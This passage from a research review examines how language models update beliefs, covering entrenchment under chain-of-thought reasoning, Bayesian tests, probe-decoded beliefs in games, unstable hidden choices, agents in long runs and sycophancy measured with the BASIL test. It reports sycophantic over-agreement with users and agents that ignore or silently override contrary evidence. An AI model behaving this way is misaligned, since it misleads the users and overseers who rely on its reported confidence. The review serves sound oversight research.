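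When the models reasoned step by step (chain of thought), the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt. It averaged 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 in ChangeMyView. The paper-review average uses absolute values, and counting the three negative scores as negative lowers it to 0.057.

Each of these slopes describes a single step of reasoning, roughly a paragraph, so the effect compounds over a longer chain. Suppose the turning point is 0.50 and the same slope applies at every step. A credence that started at 0.60 would average 0.64 after ten steps with a slope of 0.037, and 0.77 with a slope of 0.103.

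A system prompt telling the models to think critically hardly helped. The average size of the score was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no system prompt. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason at length, was significantly less entrenched than the others. He et al. say they have not studied such models systematically, so their results may not carry over to current models, many of which have had this kind of training.

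The martingale property still makes sense as a standard here, even though the models received no new evidence as they reasoned and Bayes' rule arguably doesn't apply to such changes in belief. If a reasoner can predict that more reasoning will make it more confident, it already has a reason to be more confident.

### Whose beliefs the score describes

The credences came from a judge, usually GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. The judge was instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", beginning with its belief before the first step. The score therefore measures how a model's reasoning changes a reader's belief, and some of the entrenchment may come from the judge rather than the model.

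This could explain the three negative scores, which all come from paper review under the prior-conforming prompt. If a model argued only for rejecting a paper that the judge had initially leaned toward accepting, the judge's credence in acceptance would fall.

He et al. compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of three other models and two people. The correlations were between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models, and 0.88 and 0.72 for the people, who each rated about 20 questions. This agreement is reassuring about the level of each credence, but less so about changes in credence, which are much smaller. The judges would also agree if they shared a tendency toward entrenchment. Still, a clerk who follows the invoice model's reasoning is in much the same position as the judge, so the result matters for oversight whether the entrenchment comes from the reasoning model or the judge.

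### Accuracy and debate

He and colleagues also compared the Martingale Score with accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In forecasting, the fitted Brier score was slightly below 0.25 where the Martingale Score was zero and above 0.25 where it was 0.04. The association also appeared in regressions that controlled for factors such as the choice of model and prompt. They did not establish it within paper review, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions.

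In a second set of runs, each model debated a copy of itself that took the opposite side. Entrenchment disappeared in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. In ChangeMyView, the average score fell to about 0.07. He and colleagues conclude from their overall analysis that debate reduces entrenchment. But in paper review, the average was about 0.14, well above the figure for chain of thought. Debate may therefore reduce entrenchment for some kinds of question and not others.

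### Bayesians who fail the test

A Bayesian expects its beliefs not to change on average, but only according to its own probabilities. The Martingale Score averages over questions that an experimenter chose and whatever evidence turned up, so a perfect Bayesian can fail the test if its probabilities don't match those questions.

Suppose an underconfident model gives a credence of 0.60 to claims that are true 80% of the time and 0.40 to claims that are true 20% of the time. It then sees weak evidence for or against a claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in either direction. From 0.60, it moves to 0.69 or 0.50. It expects favourable evidence 52% of the time but sees it 56% of the time, because more of these claims are true than it thinks. Its average posterior is therefore 0.608. From 0.40, the average is 0.392. The average updates differ by 0.016 and the starting credences by 0.20, so the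 score is about 0.08. That is as high as many of the scores He and colleagues found, even though every update was correct.

Accuracy can distinguish the two explanations. A forecaster whose credences are on the right side of one half but too close to it will always have a Brier score better than 0.25. The model in this example starts at 0.200 and improves to 0.194. In He and colleagues' forecasting results, Brier scores were close to 0.25, and worse where the Martingale Score was higher, so underconfidence is unlikely to be the main reason for the positive Martingale Scores there. The same check is impossible for ChangeMyView, where the chain-of-thought Martingale Scores were highest on average, because its questions have no agreed answers.

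He et al. also report that credences moved slightly closer to the truth on average, measured by simple distance. This is compatible with entrenchment, because average distance can fall even when a model becomes more confident for no reason. For example, if 60% of a set of claims are true and a model moves from 0.60 to 0.70 on all of them, its average distance from the truth falls from 0.48 to 0.46, but its Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.25.

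*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. A misspecified Bayesian applies Bayes' rule correctly but has a wrong picture of what evidence to expect. Suppose the invoice model moves from 0.30 to 0.40 on every invoice. A misspecified Bayesian would produce this apparent violation if it had expected a 25% chance of finding a document that completely cleared the invoice, and no such document ever turned up. Its starting belief would still equal the average of the final beliefs it expected, since 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.30.

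Molavi proves that a sequence of beliefs can be explained as Bayesian updating, possibly with inaccurate expectations about the evidence, whenever the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. If there are finitely many hypotheses and none starts with zero probability, this condition rules out essentially nothing. He et al. cite an earlier version of Molavi's work when they call the martingale property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. But a non-zero score is evidence only against the combination of Bayes' rule and accurate expectations about the evidence.

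An overseer can use the drift to predict the model, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to a developer, who would correct an underconfident model's starting credences but an entrenched model's reasoning.

### Under-reaction and misread priors

A positive score can also come from under-reaction, which the score cannot distinguish from confirmation bias. In the earlier example, a model with an update slope of 0.5 moved from an accurate prior of 0.20 to 0.18 on average. By symmetry, it would move from 0.80 to 0.82, which gives a score of 0.06. This model gives all evidence too little weight, rather than interpreting evidence in favour of its existing view. The under-weighting matters more when the evidence contradicts the prior, because that evidence should change the credence more.

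Errors in reading the prior have the opposite effect. If a judge reads a credence 5 points too high, the starting point looks higher and the change looks 5 points lower. Across many questions, this creates a false tendency to return to the middle. With independent errors, the measured score is

(true score × V − E) / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true priors and E is the variance of the errors. If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors 0.05, a perfect Bayesian scores −0.04. A measured score of 0.037, the forecasting average, would then correspond to a true score of about 0.08. The correction could be much smaller in practice. The judge filled in all the credences for a piece of reasoning at once, so it may have made the same error at each step, and an error that stays the same cancels out of the change.

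### Too little movement for the certainty gained

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares movement, the squared change in credence, with the reduction in uncertainty. For a single update, the difference is

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2 × prior − 1) × (prior − posterior)

Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is negative whenever a credence moves further from one half. In the table of four invoices, the average movement is 0.004 and the average reduction in uncertainty is 0.024, so the model became much more certain than such small changes in credence would justify. When the mean prior is one half, the two tests detect the same thing, because the average difference equals −2 times the variance of the priors times the Martingale Score, which here is −2 × 0.05 × 0.20 = −0.02.

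Augenblick and Rabin's version always measures drift towards or away from one half, so its sign has a fixed meaning, but it cannot detect any error in an update that starts at exactly one half. They also warn about evidence that consists of something not happening. In their example, a politician will lose an election if they make a single gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises a Bayesian's credence in a win, so a long run of such days produces many small changes in the same direction. A standard statistical test could mistake this for a violation. They therefore recommend their test only for data with a total movement of at least 3. A collection of short, cautious chains of thought could fall below this limit.

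When they applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one event also tended to do so on others. The positive scores in He et al. suggest that models' beliefs instead move too little for the certainty they gain. Although the tasks and measurements differ, an overseer used to human forecasters who change their minds too often could easily misjudge a model that becomes more confident in its initial belief as it reasons.

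### Letting the model supply the evidence

Resampling tests avoid the problem caused by the experimenter's choice of questions. The researcher has the model generate the next piece of data, adds it to the prompt and reads the prediction again. Because the model generates the data from its own probabilities, the average prediction over many runs is weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose a model has seen five heads in eight coin flips and gives the next flip a 0.60 probability of heads. A researcher then lets the model write that flip itself. It writes heads in 60% of runs and tails in 40%. A Bayesian who began with every bias equally likely would then predict heads with a probability of 0.636 after heads or 0.545 after tails, which averages 0.60. A model that went to 0.68 or 0.54 would average 0.624, so its own output alone would have made it more confident in heads on average.

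Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) call such a change an "introspective hallucination" in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on artificial data from known random processes. The martingale property held when the models generated short continuations, but their predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way a Bayesian's would. The researchers concluded that the models' learning from examples in the prompt was not Bayesian.

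Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. It has a language model generate the other 50 results many times over, and stops the trial if the treatment rarely succeeds in these simulations. If the model's predictions drift, the decision may depend on how many imaginary patients the model generated first, or in what order.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but measure how much accuracy is lost. They use log loss, which penalizes a model more the less probability it gave to what happened next. Before scoring the models, they mixed 1% of even guessing into each model's probabilities. After 256 examples of a random sequence of zeros and ones, the log loss of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was only 0.020 bits per prediction higher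 than a Bayesian's, and that of the 14-billion-parameter version was 0.011 bits higher. The smaller model's probabilities differed from the Bayesian ones by about 4 percentage points on average.

Chlon and colleagues also prove that averaging the model's predictions over many orders of the examples gives an expected loss no higher than using one arbitrary order. Someone who can run the model several times should therefore shuffle the evidence each time and average the predictions.

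A low average penalty is less reassuring for an overseer who wants to know whether the model would have reached the same belief after reading the same files in a different order than it is for someone who only wants accurate predictions. Chlon and colleagues' bound allows two orders to give probabilities that typically differ by as much as 17 percentage points, even when the penalty is only 0.020 bits.

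### Drift that settles, and training to remove it

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the resampling idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, so that it could see its previous answers. They read the exact probability of each option from the token probabilities, without any written reasoning. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled.

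The researchers suggest that a few of the model's own answers give it information about its uncertainty. If it has written C, A, C, C, for example, those answers indicate that C is its most likely answer but that A is also plausible. To provide this information from the start, the researchers asked the question separately several times and put the answers, called "seed answers", in the prompt. Five seed answers removed most of the early drift.

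They also trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to remove the drift. Their self-consistency loss compares a model's prediction for an early answer with its prediction for a later one:

loss = average of −Σ later probability × log(earlier probability)

The sum covers the answer options, and each probability is an average over several generated sequences. Training holds the later probabilities fixed and adjusts only the earlier ones. If a model starts at 0.70 for option C but settles at 0.55, training pushes the 0.70 towards 0.55. After training on questions from one benchmark, both models' probabilities drifted much less on that benchmark and on two others.

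Settled beliefs were sometimes worse than direct answers. On the benchmark used for training, Llama answered 78% of questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers used its settled answers without seeds. Adding five seed answers brought accuracy back to 78%, and the trained version with five seeds scored 77%. Training and five seeds together reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on this benchmark from 0.107 to 0.067. On a science benchmark, the trained model with one seed had a gap of 0.194, compared with 0.125 for the original model asked directly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't ensure good calibration.

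The greater limitation for an overseer is that these tests give the model nothing new except its own output. A model can do well by learning to ignore its earlier answers, which is sensible because they add no information about the question. Kim and colleagues did not test whether their trained models also became less responsive to outside evidence.

### What entrenchment tells an overseer

Entrenchment makes a change of belief more predictable, but perhaps not by much for any single step. He and colleagues deliberately chose a slope as their score rather than a measure of how much variation the prior explains. If the score is 0.10, priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and changes have a standard deviation of 0.10, the prior explains only about 6% of the variation in the changes. If both also follow a bell curve, an observer who guesses the direction from the prior will be right about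 58% of the time. The advantage grows over a long chain of thought, because the drift continues in the same direction while the other changes partly cancel out.

The same drift makes the final credence a worse guide to what evidence the model found. Suppose the invoice model starts at 0.60, reasons for ten steps and ends at 0.77. At the average rate for ChangeMyView, it would usually reach 0.77 without finding any evidence, but a clerk who assumed Bayes' rule would infer that it had found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. A fitted observer would compare the final credence with 0.77 instead of 0.60, so a credence still at 0.60 after ten steps would suggest that the model had found a reason to doubt the fraud.

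## Updating over long interactions

An observer who measures a model's update slope early in an interaction can use it to predict later updates only if the slope stays the same. Sobotka and colleagues tested this with language models playing games and found that the models followed Bayes' rule less closely as a game went on. Based on this decline, they warn that models may become less predictable to people. The decline could reflect a change in how the models update, or only in how well the researchers could measure their beliefs.

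### Three games with a hidden fact

In each game, a player has to infer something hidden from how the others behave:

- In the repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent choose action A or B at the same time, round after round, and a table gives the points for each combination. The model sees the table and all past moves, but not the opponent's strategy, which is a fixed probability of playing A.
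- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among those who have not folded wins.
- In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words, and all but one of them know which word is the secret one. The remaining player, the chameleon, has to bluff. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

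The researchers used three open models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They told the models to reply with only a move. To measure internal beliefs, they trained a linear probe to identify the hidden fact from weighted sums of the model's activations. They took these activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. To measure stated beliefs, they added a question to the same prompt. When the question had a short list of possible answers, they used the probability the model gave to each answer token.

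In the matrix games, each round used a new prompt that listed all the earlier moves. By round 15 this list was only about 15 short lines, so a decline in these games comes from having more evidence to combine, not from a very long prompt.

### Internal and stated beliefs

Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of the five tasks: inferring the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the equilibrium of a matrix game (a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone). The exception was inferring the secret word in The Chameleon. For that task, the researchers compared the activations with the model's own representations of the candidate words instead of training a probe.

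The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on hundreds or thousands of games labelled with the right answers, while the model had no training for the question. As a check, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the information in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. It was near chance at predicting the equilibrium and which of two types the opponent was, so the model must have done some of the inference for these itself.

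Accuracy fell when an inference took several steps. When the prompt gave one candidate strategy for each type of opponent, the probes on the larger models identified the type over 75% of the time. Accuracy was below 65% when each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds, and sometimes near chance when the model had to work out the strategies from the payoffs. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before stating a belief, did better with red and blue rounds than without them.

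### How updates change from round to round

Suppose the prompt describes two types of opponent, one that plays A with probability 0.8 and one that plays A with probability 0.4. After an A, Bayes' rule adds log(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69 to the log odds of the first type. After a B, it adds log(0.2 / 0.6) = −1.10. A Bayesian who starts at 0.50 moves to 0.67 after an A or 0.25 after a B. If a probe showed the model moving only to 0.60 after an A, the observed update would be 0.41 in log odds, or 0.58 times the expected one.

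The expected update after an A is still 0.69 in round 11, because this opponent's moves don't depend on the past. So a falling update slope can't be explained by the model being nearly certain by then.

Sobotka and colleagues calculated the BCC separately for each round, using the probe's probabilities for internal beliefs and the model's answers for stated ones. In the matrix games, the likelihoods came from the strategies in the prompt. In poker, nobody knows how likely a player with a certain card is to bet, so the researchers got the likelihoods from the model playing the opponent. They told it that it held each possible card in turn, and recorded the probability it assigned to the actual bet. They did the same with clues in The Chameleon. In these two games, the BCC tests whether a model's inferences about other players match how such players behave.

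In early rounds, internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated beliefs did, but both got worse over time. The BCC of internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by turn 3 of the other two games. In the matrix games, Llama's update slope started near 1 and then dropped. Late evidence still moved its beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough. Slopes fell similarly for other models and in the other games. The decline also appeared when the researchers presented the matrix game as a chief executive's business decisions and The Chameleon as a hunt for a corporate spy.

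A falling slope can lower the BCC without any increase in noise. In the slope-and-noise model, reducing the slope from 1 to 0.33 lowers the BCC from 0.80 to 0.40 if the noise and the strength of the evidence stay the same. A fitted observer who had measured the slope for each round would then predict late updates as accurately, in absolute terms, as early ones. An observer who had measured it only in the first rounds would keep using a slope near 1 and make the same growing errors as the Bayes-assuming observer.

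### Could the probe cause the decline?

The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the same decline appeared in stated beliefs, which are measured without a probe. Sobotka and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose activations outsiders can't access. Across 500 matrix games, the BCC and the slope of the models' stated beliefs fell from round to round. They fell more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude, which reasoned before answering.

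The researchers also checked whether the linear probes were too simple or had learned to do the inference on their own. A more flexible, nonlinear probe lost accuracy in the same way when the inference needed more steps. Another check measured how easily a probe could learn the opponent's type, by counting the bits needed to send the right answers to someone who already has the activations. Llama's activations shortened this message by a factor of up to 1.85. The activations therefore probably contain information about the opponent's type, but these results don't establish that a probe reads it equally well in round 2 and round 12.

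A model might depart from Bayesian updating by tracking only the proportion of As. After four As in five rounds, a Bayesian's credence in the first type is 0.84. After 16 in 20, it is 0.999, because the same proportion is much stronger evidence over more rounds. The model would have the same credence both times. One more A would raise the proportion by 0.033 after five rounds but by 0.010 after 20, so the model's updates would shrink to less than a third of their earlier size.

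A linear probe could produce the same pattern even if the model's activations contained the information needed for a correct update. A Bayesian calculation multiplies the proportion by the number of rounds. If the activations contained these two quantities separately, a single linear probe used for every round could add them but not multiply them. Training a separate probe for each round would help show whether the pattern comes from the model or the probe.

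The matrix games are the best evidence of a real decline, because each move is equally informative in every round. In poker and The Chameleon, later bets and clues may be less informative than earlier ones, which would lower the BCC even if the model's updating stayed the same. Poker hands that reach a third round of betting are also unusual, since at least two players must have stayed in.

### Other results on accumulating evidence

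The larger models in Samanta and colleagues' coin-flipping experiment made the opposite mistake, often moving too far towards 0 or 1 as flips accumulated. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the two tasks have different correct answers. After 16 As in 20 rounds, a Bayesian should assign a probability of 0.999 to the opponent being the type that favours A. After 16 heads in 20 flips of a coin that could have any bias, it should assign only 0.77 to heads on the next flip. A model that answered 0.90 to both would be under-reacting in the game and over-reacting with the coin. An overseer therefore can't assume that models generally start to under-react as evidence accumulates.

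In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models that reasoned stayed close to the Bayesian answer through all six experiments when the prompt gave them exact likelihoods. The test compares whole posteriors rather than individual updates, so a model that consistently updates too little can appear to get worse over time. For example, a model that made half the required update every time would fall further behind in log odds with each experiment, even though its updates had not become less accurate.

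*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracked the probability that Qwen3 models assigned to the true answer during games of Twenty Questions. The models struggled to update even when they asked good questions, but further training made their updates coherent. Developers may therefore be able to train away poor updating over many turns, at least in a narrow task.

### Does a decodable estimate count as a belief?

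Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" as game theory does, to mean an estimate of a hidden fact that a player needs to choose well. The game determines the true answer, so they judge a belief mainly by its accuracy. They prefer linear probes because every component of the model begins by taking weighted sums of the activations. This means the model's next step can use whatever a linear probe can find.

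By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, such an estimate does well on accuracy but less well on use. To test its use, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the model's activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different belief, such as that the opponent had a stronger card. They then compared the model's moves with those it made when the opponent really did have one. In the matrix games, this "steering" brought the model's play closer to the target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. It did no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker, or in The Chameleon, where the researchers had no trained probe to supply the direction.

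The researchers accept that a model may act on a richer representation that the probe captures only in part. If so, the decline in the decoded belief may have little effect on what the model does next. To forecast the model's moves, an overseer would have to check whether those moves also became less responsive to evidence.

In round 15, a probe needed only about 20 passes through its training data to recover the opponent's first or latest move almost perfectly from Llama's activations. But by then, Llama's decoded belief about the opponent's type gave too little weight to the latest move. This is another reason to distinguish the information a probe can find from the information that influences the model.

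### The gap between beliefs and actions

The researchers also calculated how many points a model would have won by choosing the best response to its own decoded belief, whether or not it actually used that belief. In about 95% of the matrix games, this response would have had a higher expected payoff than the model's actual play. Llama's play was only 34% of the way from random choice to the best possible play against the opponent's true strategy, while best responses to its decoded beliefs would have taken it more than 97% of the way. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs also beat their actual play.

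Some of what Sobotka and colleagues call a belief–action gap here has nothing to do with beliefs. They drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of such games one action earns more points whatever the opponent does. In their example prompt, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, while action A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so a player needs no belief about the opponent to choose B.

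A preference for certain letters explains part of the loss. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when that response was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. The preference for A remained when the researchers listed B first. The 95% figure also counts small losses, because a model that gives any probability to the worse action does worse on average than one that always picks the better action. But the conclusion was the same when the researchers considered only each model's most probable move.

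Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves considerably and weakened the letter preference, but did not consistently improve their payoffs. Good play did not require a decodable belief either. Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time when it had to work out the strategies from payoffs, the condition in which probes were worst at identifying the type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have responded directly to the past moves and the payoffs without identifying the type.

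The gap is much smaller in newer models, at least in simple games. For GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, the best response to its stated belief did better than its own play in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. An overseer who tested the model only on two-action games would have overestimated how well its actions follow from its stated beliefs.

### Choices that the model never wrote down

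An overseer may want to know about a conclusion that a model reached earlier but did not state. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether such a conclusion lasts. They asked a model to secretly choose one of ten numbers, or one of ten things such as animals, and then answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, they copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked the model there which item it had chosen, so that this question did not appear in the game itself.

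The models, from 2024 and 2025, changed their choice at least once in nearly every game. The table gives the percentage of turns on which the choice changed.

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Things | Things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | – | 23% | – |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

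GPT-4o never contradicted its own earlier answers, so a person playing against it would have noticed nothing wrong. Reasoning made the hidden choice more stable in some cases and less stable in others.

It may be misleading to call this a changing belief. If the model had not settled on an item, each reply in the side branch may have been a new guess that fitted its answers so far. DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning switched items more often than GPT-4o, but the probabilities behind its choices shifted much less from turn to turn, with an average KL divergence of 0.09 compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. It may have been switching between items with nearly equal probabilities. Some shifts are correct, because a model that is unsure what it chose should rule out items that conflict with its own answers.

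Suppose a clerk asks the invoice model to decide privately which of ten invoices is the most suspicious, then asks for its choice an hour later. The model may not pick an invoice until it has to name one. Luo and colleagues found that a model's choice lasted if the text contained it, so the clerk should have the model write its choice down at the start.

A Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters was also trained to keep its probabilities close to those at the start of the game. Its choice then changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but it still contradicted itself in every game. Training it simply to name its original choice reduced contradictions to 14% of games, but the choice still changed on 32% of turns.

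Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, tested whether a model's belief stayed consistent as the text grew. They used multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, to separate stability from ability. Greater size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. The same training also led to more logical errors.

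Reading alone can also change what a model says it believes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models read political books and other texts of up to 80,000 words, and asked them 51 political questions before and after. Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18% and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. With conservative texts, longer reading generally produced more changes, while with progressive texts the changes tended to come early. Changing an answer after reading an argument isn't necessarily an error, and these questions have no agreed likelihoods to check the change against. But an overseer who tested a model's views with an empty context would not know what they were after the model had read a long text.

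### Long runs by agents

Agents may take thousands of actions in one run, far more than in any of the games above. Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for most of their work, so studies of agents usually look for signs that evidence had no effect.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step of the agents' written reasoning, for example as forming a hypothesis or updating a belief. In 68% of runs, the agent ignored a result it had obtained. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of runs, and it revised a belief after evidence against it in only 26%.

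These figures don't translate into an update slope. A run counts as ignoring evidence if the agent overlooks even one result, so longer runs are more likely to qualify. An agent that overlooked 2% of its results would be counted as ignoring evidence in 64% of runs with 50 results. The rate was also highest, at 82%, in routine procedures, where an expected result might need no comment. The 60% rate in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown substance, is more worrying.

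*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) measured how long models could continue an interactive story without breaking its established commitments. Only 42% of GPT-5.2's stories reached 20 turns without doing so. A constant risk of about 4% per turn would produce that figure, and stories would then last about 23 turns on average. GPT-5.2's stories lasted 33 turns on average. More stories had failed by later turns, but there is no sign that the risk per turn rose as a story went on.

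Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, looked more closely at cases where agents ignore evidence. They studied small trained agents doing household tasks in a text-based simulation, where an agent might see a knife on a table and then go looking for a knife. They selected 100 such cases and measured how strongly the agent favoured "yes" over "no" on the relevant question at three points. Before choosing an action, the agents favoured neither answer. After choosing one, but before seeing its result, they strongly favoured the wrong answer. Seeing the result barely changed this. When the researchers added a correct description of the situation to the text, the agents favoured the right answer and succeeded more often.

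Wang and colleagues selected these cases because the agent had ignored something, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is. But they suggest that one cause is an agent treating its own action as evidence that the action worked, which an overseer could watch for.

Newer agents may notice evidence and still not act on it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) altered the data behind biology questions given to agents running on Claude models. Harmless edits, such as reordering the data, changed answers no more often than running the same test twice. When the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, the agents noticed the loss but still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, often by eliminating other options or relying on memory. Agents often kept their answer even when the researchers reversed the evidence. A strong prior could justify this,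 since a biologist might also distrust data that contradicted well-known facts, but most of the agents that kept their answer never mentioned a conflict. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which audited 64 long research runs by nine agents, also found agents accepting results despite contradictory evidence.

The longest test, *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. It had agents forecast 330 real events while it released the news of early 2026 one day at a time. One run by GPT-5.5 lasted 3,700 turns, and its software had to condense the earlier text several times to make room. The agents' predictions generally became more accurate over the three months, so they were learning something from the news. GPT-5.5's updates on who would become prime minister of Nepal went in the same direction as a prediction market's but came later. On the Super Bowl, it was ahead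 of the market. How often agents updated also depended on their instructions. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the rest, until the researchers prompted them to reconsider.

Goel and colleagues also saw agents treat explanations and lessons from their own notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. Suppose the invoice model reaches a credence of 0.72 in fraud but records only that the invoice is fraudulent. It later finds evidence of honesty with a likelihood ratio of 6, which should bring its credence back to 0.30. If it treats its note as nearly certain and starts from 0.99, the same evidence lowers its credence only to 0.94. An overseer would probably conclude that the model had under-reacted, although it updated by the right amount. The overseer can find the actual mistake in the note, which left out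 the credence.

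## Updating under persuasion and social pressure

Much of a model's input in a conversation is somebody's opinion, and an opinion can be evidence. If an experienced clerk says that an invoice looks fraudulent, a Bayesian should take this into account, because such a clerk says it more often about fraudulent invoices than about genuine ones. When a model moves towards the user's opinion, critics often call it sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, but this is a fault only if the model moves further than the opinion warrants.

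Suppose the invoice model's credence in fraud is 0.40, and the clerk then calls the invoice suspicious. The clerk says this of 60% of fraudulent invoices and 40% of genuine ones, so the remark has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The credence should rise to 0.50, but it rises to 0.75, as if the likelihood ratio were 4.5. In log odds, the expected update is 0.41 and the observed update is 1.50, so the model has moved 3.7 times as far as it should. The clerk may take the 0.75 as a second opinion in favour of fraud, although the model's credence was below 0.50 before the clerk's remark.

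Counting how often models agree with wrong opinions doesn't measure this excess. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, if the model was unsure and the user seemed likely to know. A model can also overreact without changing its answer, for example by raising its confidence in that answer from 0.55 to 0.90.

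### Separating deference from sycophancy

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, designed a test that treats opinions as possible evidence and doesn't need to know the right answers. They ask a model for its prior for some outcome, and for the probability of a piece of evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior that these figures imply. They compare it with the posterior the model states in three conditions:

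- abstract, in which the prompt contains the evidence but nobody's opinion
- third party, in which a named person also believes that the outcome will happen
- user, in which the same sentence begins with "I believe".

The change from the abstract to the third-party condition measures how much the model defers to anyone's opinion. Any further change in the user condition measures sycophancy, the extra weight the model gives an opinion because it is the user's.

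In the invoice example, suppose the same remark from another clerk with the same record would have moved the model from 0.40 to 0.60, a change of 0.81 in log odds. The total update of 1.50 then has three parts: 0.41 that the remark warrants, 0.41 of over-reaction to anyone's opinion, and 0.69 of sycophancy. *BASIL* can isolate the sycophancy but not the other two parts, because it doesn't elicit the model's estimate of how reliable the person is. It also assumes that the user is no better informed than the third party, which may be false when users describe their own affairs.

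The models predicted how a conversation would end, judged whether an action in a short story was moral, and judged whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular country. They stated each probability as a percentage. The table shows the average changes in log odds.

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.08 | 0.62 |
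| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The extra effect of an opinion being the user's was statistically significant in all six models, but its size varied greatly. It would move a credence of 0.50 to 0.76 in the smallest Llama model, but only to 0.52 in GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. About four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's total change came from hearing an opinion, regardless of whose it was. If only the abstract and user conditions had been compared, all of that change would have been classified as sycophancy.

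Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each stated posterior was from the one Bayes' rule implied. When a model had already updated too far, a push from the user necessarily increased the error, because it raised a number that was already too high. When the model had not updated far enough, the push usually reduced the error. Across all cases, the user's opinion raised the average error in four models and lowered it in two. The Bayesian posterior does not account for the user's opinion, so this measure counts even a warranted move as an error.

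A model that under-reacts to documents and over-reacts to its user may still reach the right credence when the user is right, so an overseer who reads only the final credence could mistake these two errors for good judgement. The same model will be badly wrong when the user is wrong.

### Who makes the claim

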